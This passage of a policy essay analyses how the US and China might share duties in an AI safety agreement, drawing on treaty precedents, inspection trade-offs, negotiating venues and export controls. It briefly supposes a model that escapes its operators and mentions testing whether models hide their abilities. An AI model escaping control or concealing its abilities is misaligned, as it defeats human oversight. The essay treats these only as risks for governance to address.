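A freeze takes away the growth each side had planned, even though nobody has to switch anything off. If A has 10 units and expected to reach 12, while B has 2 and expected to reach 8, A would lose 2 units of growth and B would lose 6. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported Chinese experts' view that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China because they were anxious that it was catching up. If A proposed a freeze just when B was growing faster, B's experts would probably say the same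 about A.

If training a competitive model takes two units, the equal cut would leave A able to train two at once and B unable to train any. A could still present the cut as generous, since it would give up five units and B only one.

Under the common ceiling, A has to give up 4 units immediately, while B can triple its compute before the rule affects it. American officials would probably see this as disarmament. B's room to grow would be worth little if A controlled the supply of chips, so a Chinese negotiator would likely raise export controls at the same meeting.

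The effect of a limit on training runs depends on where the negotiators set it. Suppose no run may use more than 180 unit-days, where a unit-day is one unit working for one day. A could finish the largest permitted run in 18 days and B in 90. Both could train a model of the same size, but A could train five in the time B took to train one. At a limit of 1,800 unit-days, A would need six months and B about two and a half years. Such a limit would hardly constrain B, but it would not help B catch up either.

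The real gap in compute may be wider than in this example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them, or about one in 18, to China. The true figure for China could be higher, because another 3.36 million chips belonged to smaller or unknown owners, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

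In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. By their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers in both countries had already passed the limit by 2025.

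Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would cede the American lead. That may be true in the long run, but people could keep using existing models, so the country with the best model at signing would keep its lead at first. The other country could normally hope to catch up by using compute more efficiently, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. But their treaty would also restrict the research behind these savings, to keep AI from becoming more dangerous within the compute limit. A Chinese negotiator might notice that this restriction would also preserve whatever lead American models had at the start.

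### The case for identical duties

Identical obligations spare both governments embarrassment at home. If the obligations differ, the government with the lighter one has to tell its people that it is the junior party, and the other has to explain why it accepted less from its rival. Identical obligations are also simpler, because nobody has to negotiate which countries belong in which class or when a country should move from one to another.

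Identical duties can also protect each government against a change in which country leads in AI. Neither knows who will be ahead in ten years, and a government that writes extra duties for the leader into an agreement may later have to meet them itself. This argument is weaker for a government that is confident of staying ahead, as many American officials seem to be.

However, an equal duty does not give the parties equal status if only one of them wrote it. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-owned China Daily compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. That complaint could apply even to rules that bind every member equally.

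### The case for different duties

The argument for differentiated duties starts from the unequal positions in the worked example. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the argument more fully. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. The report puts US private investment in AI in 2024 at nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. It also argues that developing countries bear heavy costs of complying with international rules but have little influence on the decisions behind them.

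As a remedy, the report proposes to share responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". The most advanced developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. The principle is reasonable because a country with no frontier developers can do little to make frontier models safe, and may need its money for hospitals or power stations.

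The principle is harder to apply to China, the country whose place matters most to an agreement with the United States. China is a middle-income country with an average income far below the American one, but it is also one of the two leaders in technological capacity. The two criteria therefore support opposite conclusions about its obligations.

### China's two positions

Chinese officials and scholars describe China as both a leading AI power and a developing country. Xiao calls China and the United States "the world's two leading AI powers", and the foreign ministry used similar words when it announced the AI dialogue in May 2026. But China also calls itself the world's largest developing country and presents itself as a voice for other developing countries in debates about AI.

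China can claim an equal part in writing the rules as a leading power, and can ask for more time, lighter limits or access to technology as a developing country. Beijing has long argued this way about nuclear weapons, insisting on its standing as a nuclear power while saying that the United States and Russia should cut first because they have far more warheads. If it took the same approach to compute, it would ask the United States to reduce its stock before China accepted any limit.

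The United States has a similar choice. Its officials can call China a peer when they want it to accept safety duties, and a dangerous rival when they want to deny it chips. A freeze would suit them while they are ahead, but if China took the lead, they would probably prefer a common ceiling. Either government can test its own proposal by asking whether it would accept the same terms with the positions reversed.

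China has shown in trade that it can keep its status as a developing country without using all the privileges that come with it. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization, though Chinese officials stressed that it remained a developing country. An AI agreement might similarly let China accept a leader's duties without changing its status.

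One way to do this is to apply a duty to any developer that reaches a threshold, based on, for example, the size of its training runs or its models' results in a test of dangerous abilities. A Chinese company that reached the threshold would take on the same duty as an American one, and Beijing would not have to concede anything about its level of development. Some Chinese companies might be open to this. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which calls for leading developers to be responsible for frontier models.

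The threshold itself can still be unfair, because a negotiator can set it just high enough to exempt the home country's companies while still covering a rival's. Each side would need to see how many of its own developers the rule would cover now and after a few years of expected growth.

### Treaties that sorted countries into classes

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) creates two classes of country. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. All other parties must renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear material. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections.

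In return, all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and promise each other the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no deadline. The parties extended this unequal treaty indefinitely in 1995, although India has never joined and objects to the two classes. China condemned the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, even though the treaty placed it in the privileged class.

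An AI treaty on this model would presumably put both the United States and China in the upper class, so it would not settle what they owe each other. It would be more relevant to a joint effort to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues has some of this structure. Its council would start with the United States and China, and countries that stay outside would face export controls. China would then be helping to deny chips to developing countries, after years of complaining that the United States denied them to China.

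The nuclear negotiators also had an easier distinction to make, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and nobody can dispute whether a country had set one off before 1967. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous, and the same model can repair a hospital's software or attack it. A promise to share peaceful AI while withholding dangerous AI would therefore be hard to keep.

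Climate negotiators tried fixed classes of countries and then mostly gave them up. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for a list of industrialised countries, but none for China and other developing countries. A few months before its adoption, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China's annual emissions overtook those of the United States in about 2006, but China remained off the list.

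Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. Richer countries are still expected to take the lead, but every party has to make some pledge. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had prepared the way in November 2014 by announcing their countries' targets together. Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's emissions would peak by around 2030. The two pledges were very different, but each leader could present his own as part of a joint effort.

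American and Chinese leaders could each announce different AI measures, such as spending on safety research, as countries do with climate measures under the Paris Agreement. Letting each country set its own limits on AI training would be much riskier, because a single reckless developer might cause a disaster even if everyone else is careful. With climate change, every tonne of carbon that one country avoids does some good even if others do nothing. Chinese officials would also remember that the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

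### Treaties that set timetables or ratios

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. The original wording is in *Article 5*, published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP).

The delay did not satisfy China or India, which held out for money and technology. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to create a fund. They also amended the treaty's preamble to mention "the developmental needs of developing countries", according to UNEP's *Annex II* (1990). UNEP's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991. The money probably helped persuade it, although the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside.

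The parties made the link between help and duty unusually explicit. According to the version of UNEP's *Article 5* now in force, developing countries' ability to comply depends on the finance and technology arriving. A country that can't comply because the help is inadequate may say so, and the others must then meet to discuss the case before they can start proceedings against it. A Chinese official who doubted American promises could find such a clause reassuring, since it lets a country respond to a broken promise without leaving the treaty.

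A later part of the same article is an even better precedent for China's double position. It gives one group of developing countries, which includes China, until 2024 to freeze their use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants. A second group, which includes India, has until 2028. China therefore accepted a stricter timetable than India while keeping its developing-country status.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. He contrasts it with the slow response to climate change, on which scientists largely agree, and describes AI as a fast-moving challenge with no consensus. AI's speed is a particular problem for the grace period. Refrigerators in developing countries could keep leaking for another decade without ruining the effort, but ten years without safety tests on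 Chinese frontier models would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. Substitutes for the chemicals were also available, and nobody expected to gain a military advantage by delaying the switch.

The measure of 0.3 kilograms per person shows that the choice of unit can matter a great deal. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a rule of equal compute per person would allow it about four times as much compute. That rule is as equal as a freeze, but American negotiators would reject it immediately.

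The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for an agreement between near-rivals about a source of military power. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and other capital ships, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. These limits resemble a cap on each country's total compute. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons, which resembles a cap on the size of a training run.

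In return for accepting the lower figure, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ratio also stopped the United States from using its larger economy to outbuild Japan by far more than 5 to 3. But many Japanese naval officers resented a treaty that ranked their country third, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Meanwhile, the powers competed in building cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less.

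China would be even less likely to sign a ratio that wrote an American lead into law, although B might be better off with a fixed 5 to 3 than with a race that took A to 30 units. A ratio would also be harder to maintain for AI than for battleships. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, but a developer can get much more out of the same chips by changing its software. Limits on compute could push competition into software research, as the limits on battleships pushed it into cruisers.

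### Which duties can be the same?

Identical obligations work best where neither side gains a lead by complying or loses much by complying first. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the example of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while competing in nearly everything else.

| Duty | Cost of identical wording | How well does symmetry work? |
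|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Small for both | Very well, as the 2024 statement suggests |
| Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | Some embarrassment, and more reports from the side with more frontier developers | Well |
| Test models before release | Depends on testing capacity and on how developers release models | Fairly well |
| Limit training | Potentially large, and very different for each side | Poorly, unless the level suits both |

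Either country can warn the other about an AI incident without revealing how its model works, and the warning is useful whichever country is ahead in AI. The country with more frontier models would probably have more accidents to report at first, and its officials may fear that the other side will exploit those reports. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of fault. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also proposes that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyberattacks. Both ideas could be written with the same wording for each country, though they might not work the same way in practice.

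A rule that required testing only before release could burden Chinese developers more than American ones and miss some of the American risk. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which they cannot recall. An American company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw or alter it later, and may use it internally for months before any release. The two governments could instead require tests both before a company uses a powerful model internally and before it gives others access. Both sides would still have the same obligation, and it would cover both open-weight models and those kept on a company's own computers.

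Chinese and American experts increasingly describe the danger in the same way, so the main disagreement over limits on training is likely to be about how to share the burden. The Straits Times reported that two days after Amodei warned in his essay about AI that helps to build better AI, China published an updated safety framework in which it noted the same tendency towards "recursive self-improvement".

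### How inspection changes the answer

But each side may also have to check the other's compliance, and most proposals for limiting AI training rely on visits to data centres to do this. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about such visits because physical access can often replace the ideal technical checks, many of which do not exist yet.

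Physical access is also a good way to learn secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* lists the secrets AI companies need to protect, including model weights, algorithms and user data. It notes that past inspection methods had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an enemy.

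Suppose each unit of compute in the worked example is in its own data centre. If both sides may visit every site, B's inspectors will see ten data centres, some running the more advanced methods, while A's inspectors will see two. A could lose more trade secrets, but it would learn where all of B's compute is, which would be valuable in a war. If each side may make only two visits a year, A's inspectors can see all of B's data centres each year, while B's inspectors can see only a fifth of A's.

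Fairer limits may require closer inspections. Under a freeze that left A with 10 units and B with 2, B would have to hide 8 more to match A, and even careless inspectors might notice. If both sides were at a common ceiling of 6, a single hidden unit would put the side that hid it ahead. A Chinese negotiator who rejects a freeze in favour of a common ceiling should therefore expect American demands for more access, and should make similar demands in return.

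Hidden sites are the weakest point in such a system. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as the compute needed to break the rules shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes impractical before the other parts of enforcement do. They consider only technical feasibility, not the objections about sovereignty and commerce that could stop a government from letting inspectors in.

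Both governments have reasons to raise those objections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up Cold War arms control, and that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper considers an AI agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because Washington and its allies fear Chinese espionage. Leaving China out would protect secrets, but the agency could not inspect Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials would have good reason to call it containment.

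The Soviet Union eventually accepted foreign inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, both superpowers agreed to eliminate theirs. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for a common ceiling, because the side with more missiles gave up more. However, inspectors at a factory gate could measure what came out without learning much about how the missiles worked. Inspectors checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may have to look at what its chips are doing.

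AI inspectors could avoid some of this by counting chips and measuring electricity use without seeing the models, and engineers may one day build suitable checks into the chips. The two governments could also agree on the share of data centres that inspectors may visit, rather than the number of visits. If the share were half, A's inspectors would visit one of B's sites and B's would visit five of A's. Each side could then check the same proportion of the other's compute, but A's officials might object that B's inspectors had five times as many chances to learn something they shouldn't.

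## Who should convene the talks, and where?

People who propose meetings between the United States and China usually ask for a neutral venue. They may mean that neither side alone controls the place, invites the guests, pays the bills or writes the agenda. A meeting can be neutral in some of these ways and not in others. The two governments held their 2024 AI talks in Geneva, a neutral location, but each delegation arrived with its own idea of the agenda.

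### Place, host, funder and agenda

The location matters little when the host government only provides the venue. In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. China sent a vice-premier even to the talks in Britain, Sweden and Spain, which are NATO allies of the United States but had no part in the negotiations. Presidents can also take turns hosting, as Trump and Xi did in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

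The location of a permanent headquarters is more sensitive. In November 2026 Belgium and Chile offered to share an ocean biodiversity treaty's secretariat, which China wants to host in Xiamen. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning complained that the two countries had announced their plan without consulting the treaty's other parties. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM criticizes Belgium-Chile joint bid for BBNJ secretariat*, she also said that most major international institutions were in Europe and none were in Asia. That was an exaggeration, since the International Renewable Energy Agency is in Abu Dhabi, but a Western sponsor who wants to put a new AI body in Geneva should expect the same complaint.

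The host decides who attends which sessions. Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. China signed the summit's declaration on the first day. On the second day, Britain, the United States and other friendly governments agreed with leading companies on testing models before release, and China was not part of that agreement. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that China was welcome to acknowledge the risks of AI but not to help decide how to address them.

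A funder can influence a meeting by choosing what to pay for. Paying can also support a claim to control. When Mao argued for Xiamen, she mentioned that China was the ocean treaty's largest financial contributor. The easiest safeguard is to have each side pay for its own delegation and the organisers publish who pays for everything else.

The agenda probably matters most, because it determines whether a Chinese delegate may raise export controls or an American may raise the theft of model weights. Two chairs, one from each country, can write it together. Joint hosts can do the same for smaller events. Xinhua reported that Tsinghua University's AI governance institute and the Simon Institute, a Swiss organisation that works on long-term governance, jointly ran a side event during the UN's AI meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

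### Seven venues compared

A good venue is one that both sides can attend and that neither can present as a victory. Participants should understand AI systems, be able to speak confidentially, and have some way of getting a decision from their governments. No existing venue meets all these criteria well, partly because they conflict. For example, a public meeting of many countries gives its results more legitimacy, but nobody at such a meeting will describe a laboratory's security failure.

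| Venue | Can both sides attend? | Who could claim a win? | Technical knowledge | Confidentiality | Route to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks in a third country | Yes | Neither, if they share the agenda | Depends on the delegations | High | Direct |
| Expert meetings in Singapore | Yes, for now | Mainly Singapore | High | Good in small meetings | Indirect |
| Private mediator | Yes, though rarely as governments | Neither | High if companies come | High | Indirect |
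| United Nations | Yes, but the US objects to its role | China | Mixed | Low | Slow |
| AI summits | Yes | The host | High | Low | Non-binding declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No, China is not a member | The US and its allies | Very high | Fairly good | Through each institute |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, but the US has not joined | China | Unproven | Unproven | Votes without the US |

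### What each government has signed

In 2023 and 2024 the two governments often supported the same texts. The United States led a General Assembly resolution in March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. In July China led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Neither resolution covered military uses or was binding, so each government gave up little by supporting the other's.

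| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Two General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Supported both | Supported both |
| Seoul AI summit's ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Stayed out |
| Military AI blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Stayed out |
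| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Military AI declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| Appointment of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted for |
| New Delhi AI summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

American policy changed under Donald Trump. At the Paris summit, Vice-President J. D. Vance warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at the New Delhi summit, but his government still signed the declaration there. The Trump administration will evidently sign a multilateral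 text if it is loose enough.

Chinese officials say they prefer the UN. At the July meeting in Geneva, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called it the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). But China does not join every broad agreement. In Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed the military AI blueprint, but China declined. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The blueprint covered far more than nuclear weapons, so its contents may explain the refusal. China may also have been reluctant to sign a text that the Netherlands, South Korea and other American partners had prepared. Either way, Americans cannot assume that a larger meeting will be easier for Beijing.

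### What the United Nations can offer

The UN has created two bodies for AI. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review research on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss what to do. Both exclude military AI.

The vote to appoint the panel shows how much support China can find at the UN. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and regretted that a vote was needed. AP (2026) reported that the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes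 might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel.

Those allies do not support everything the UN might do on AI. On 25 November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The European Union and the United States both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026) reports that Russia had introduced the draft, which may explain some of the opposition. A sponsor who took a proposal to the UN hoping for consensus could therefore end up with a vote split between blocs.

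The United States attended the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that it sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. So Washington can object to a forum and still take part in it, although a mid-level adviser could not have negotiated much.

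The larger problem for a proposal on catastrophic risk is that most governments at the UN have other priorities. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. In them, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Capacity-building is a sensible priority for a country with few chips and no frontier developer. But this priority means China would find many allies for its requests about access to AI, while the United States would find few governments that wanted to spend the session on loss of control.

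Agreement among so many governments is also slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that finding it was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The companies that build frontier models are often excluded too. R. David Edelman, one of the Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said on Brookings' podcast that "intergovernmental" at the UN generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. The Global Dialogue is an exception, since companies and scientists attended it.

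Its future is uncertain, however. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has a three-year mandate, but that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Chinese scholars who want to attend will need American visas, which some already find hard to get. António Guterres, who pushed for both bodies, is leaving after ten years as secretary-general, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical. The United States and China can each veto any candidate in the Security Council, so the next secretary-general will at least be someone both governments were prepared to accept, which is useful in a mediator.

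### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. Several other founders had not yet ratified the agreement in the autumn, and it is unclear whether it was in force by early December.

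On paper, WAICO treats its members equally. Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, explains in the Kommersant article *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that the agreement gives each member one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and is open to every state. But its headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the agreement's official records. The agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget can come from one donor and creates no permanent body of independent scientists. Sytnik, whose country helped to found WAICO, thinks it has yet to prove it is truly multilateral.

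No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined WAICO. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates haven't either, so even the BRICS countries are divided. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, publicly invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. China risked little by making the offer, because Washington was almost certain to ignore it. An American official could object that China drafted the rules and chose the city before inviting its rival, much as Chinese commentators object to American plans.

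The organisation's first summit, in Beijing, also showed how easily a country can use a forum to attack an absent one. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that an Iranian foreign ministry official used the summit to accuse the United States and Israel of using AI to help kill 168 pupils at a school. Military AI is outside the organisation's remit.

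Western governments should still take WAICO seriously. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that it can influence how countries use AI without formal authority. It also has some international standing because Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That helps China, but it makes the UN look less neutral to Americans who already distrust it. WAICO is a poor place for the two leading powers to negotiate an agreement on catastrophic risk, though it may later be useful for persuading other countries to adopt what the two have agreed.

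### Summits and safety institutes

The AI summits that began at Bletchley have included both governments every time. Bletchley was about the dangers of frontier models, but Paris and New Delhi gave much more attention to investment, access and economic development. Heads of state and company executives attend, so the summits get publicity and are useful for announcing agreements that negotiators have already reached. They are less useful for the negotiations themselves, because each host has a few days and wants a success.

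Switzerland, which belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It could offer the two delegations a private room beside the public event, without making their talks depend on the summit's declaration, but it would need to start arranging this early. A Chinese co-chair for the sessions on frontier risk would reassure Beijing more than an invitation to comment on a finished draft.

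The network of AI safety institutes has the opposite strengths. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement and evaluation. Its members' government specialists have tested models together, and they would give the best answer to a technical question, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. But China is not a member, which gives Chinese officials an easy example of rules made without them.

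Admitting China as a full member would be difficult because its counterpart, CnAISDA, may have little testing experience to contribute, and some members would worry about revealing how they search for dangerous abilities. The network could begin with a joint exercise on an open-weight model, which both sides can already download. China is meanwhile promoting its own version of the network. Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT launched an initiative at a UN agency's summit in July to pool testing capacity and benchmarks from around the world. If the two projects diverge, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each pass its own tests without either government knowing what the other's result meant.

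That agency, the International Telecommunication Union, might be able to connect them. It sets technical standards. Its current head is American, and her predecessor was Chinese. Its new AI commission includes executives from Nvidia and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, though the commission's job is to widen access to technology, not to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Small meetings in third countries

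Singapore hosted the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus, and it has good technical staff and good relations with both powers. It belongs to the safety institute network and to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Sytnik reports that Singapore is considering an invitation to join WAICO.

Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and the Chinese-led WAICO in July, but Washington may not let it stay in both. According to Sytnik, American officials then drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. The draft is not yet policy. If it is adopted, the countries best placed to host talks will have to choose a side, and the United States will have fewer places to meet China quietly.

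Private mediators can move faster than governments and are easier to disown. The Financial Times reported that the Shaikh Group, which mostly mediates in Middle Eastern conflicts, brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to Geneva in 2023 to meet Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University. Most unofficial dialogues lack company staff. But a mediator has no authority over anyone and has an interest in describing the talks as promising. Sponsors should ask who is paying and who will report to each government afterwards.

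### Speed or legitimacy?

Talks between only the US and Chinese governments can be fast. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 had produced an incident channel by the end of September, whereas the UN scientific panel that governments promised in September 2024 published its first report almost two years later. But bilateral talks can also stop when leaders lose interest, as they did for two years after Geneva. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

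A two-country deal also leaves out everyone else who would suffer from an AI disaster. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, after years of slow talks among a larger group in Geneva. More than a hundred countries eventually joined, but China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected its drafters' nuclear monopoly. India or Brazil might make a similar complaint about an AI deal that China helped write.

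Dividing the work could secure some of both advantages. The UN panel would say what the evidence shows about AI risks, and the American and Chinese governments would negotiate their commitments with each other. This suits the panel, whose co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. It has two American and two Chinese members, who serve as individuals. Negotiators from either country could cite its findings without relying on the word of the other's laboratories or ministries.

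Washington's vote against the panel is the obvious difficulty. American negotiators could still use the panel's findings without recognising its authority, but a president who has denounced it may not let them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance science and politics. Politics has already affected this panel, with Ukraine abstaining in the vote because it objected to a Russian member.

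An annual report may also be too slow. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, which would mean two or three doublings between reports. It plans shorter papers in between, but none of those announced so far covers loss of control or cyberattacks. For urgent questions, the two governments would need a small joint group of scientists with access to confidential information, because a panel that answers to 193 states could not easily keep such information secret.

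The division would work best for risks that the panel can describe from public research, such as safeguards on open-weight models failing after release. The two governments could then settle the sensitive details in a third country, with a shared agenda, and present any agreement at the New York session in May 2027 for others to question or join. This would give China the UN role it asks for without requiring the United States to accept UN-written rules.

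## Can risk measures be separated from export controls?

American negotiators tend to treat AI risk and chip controls as separate subjects. Chinese officials did not accept this in Geneva in 2024. They have since agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel while the controls stayed in force, so some separation seems possible. But a government can separate the two subjects in its documents while the same officials work on both.

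### Three kinds of separation

Two governments can write separate documents on AI risk and chips, give the subjects to different negotiators and ministries, or promise not to use one to enforce the other.

| Kind of separation | What it costs | What a counterpart can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents | Very little, though a text that avoids chips cannot settle disputes about them | The whole text, but not the aim behind it |
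| Different negotiators and ministries | The chance to exchange a concession on chips for one on AI risk | Who attends, but not who writes their instructions |
| A promise not to use one to enforce the other | Leverage, and sometimes evidence of smuggling | Some violations, but rarely compliance |

Keeping risk measures and export controls in separate documents has worked at least once. About two weeks after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima, the United States tightened its chip rules. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

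In a promise about enforcement, the United States could agree not to punish China for refusing a safety measure by tightening chip controls, and China could agree not to leave safety talks over the controls. The promise could also bar the use of incident reports to enforce the controls. Suppose a Chinese company reports, through the incident channel, that a model it was training in a Malaysian data centre has escaped its operators. Washington would learn from the report where the company rents its chips. If American officials used that information to prosecute the data centre, they would probably never receive another report.

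American pilots have had a promise like this since 1976. They can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the reports on. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports to penalise them, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. Pilots can trust this promise more easily because NASA has no power over their licences and they can go to court if the regulator breaks its word. A Chinese company would have much less confidence in an American court. Chinese officials could also cite 1999 reports in US newspapers that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

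### What the November rule requires

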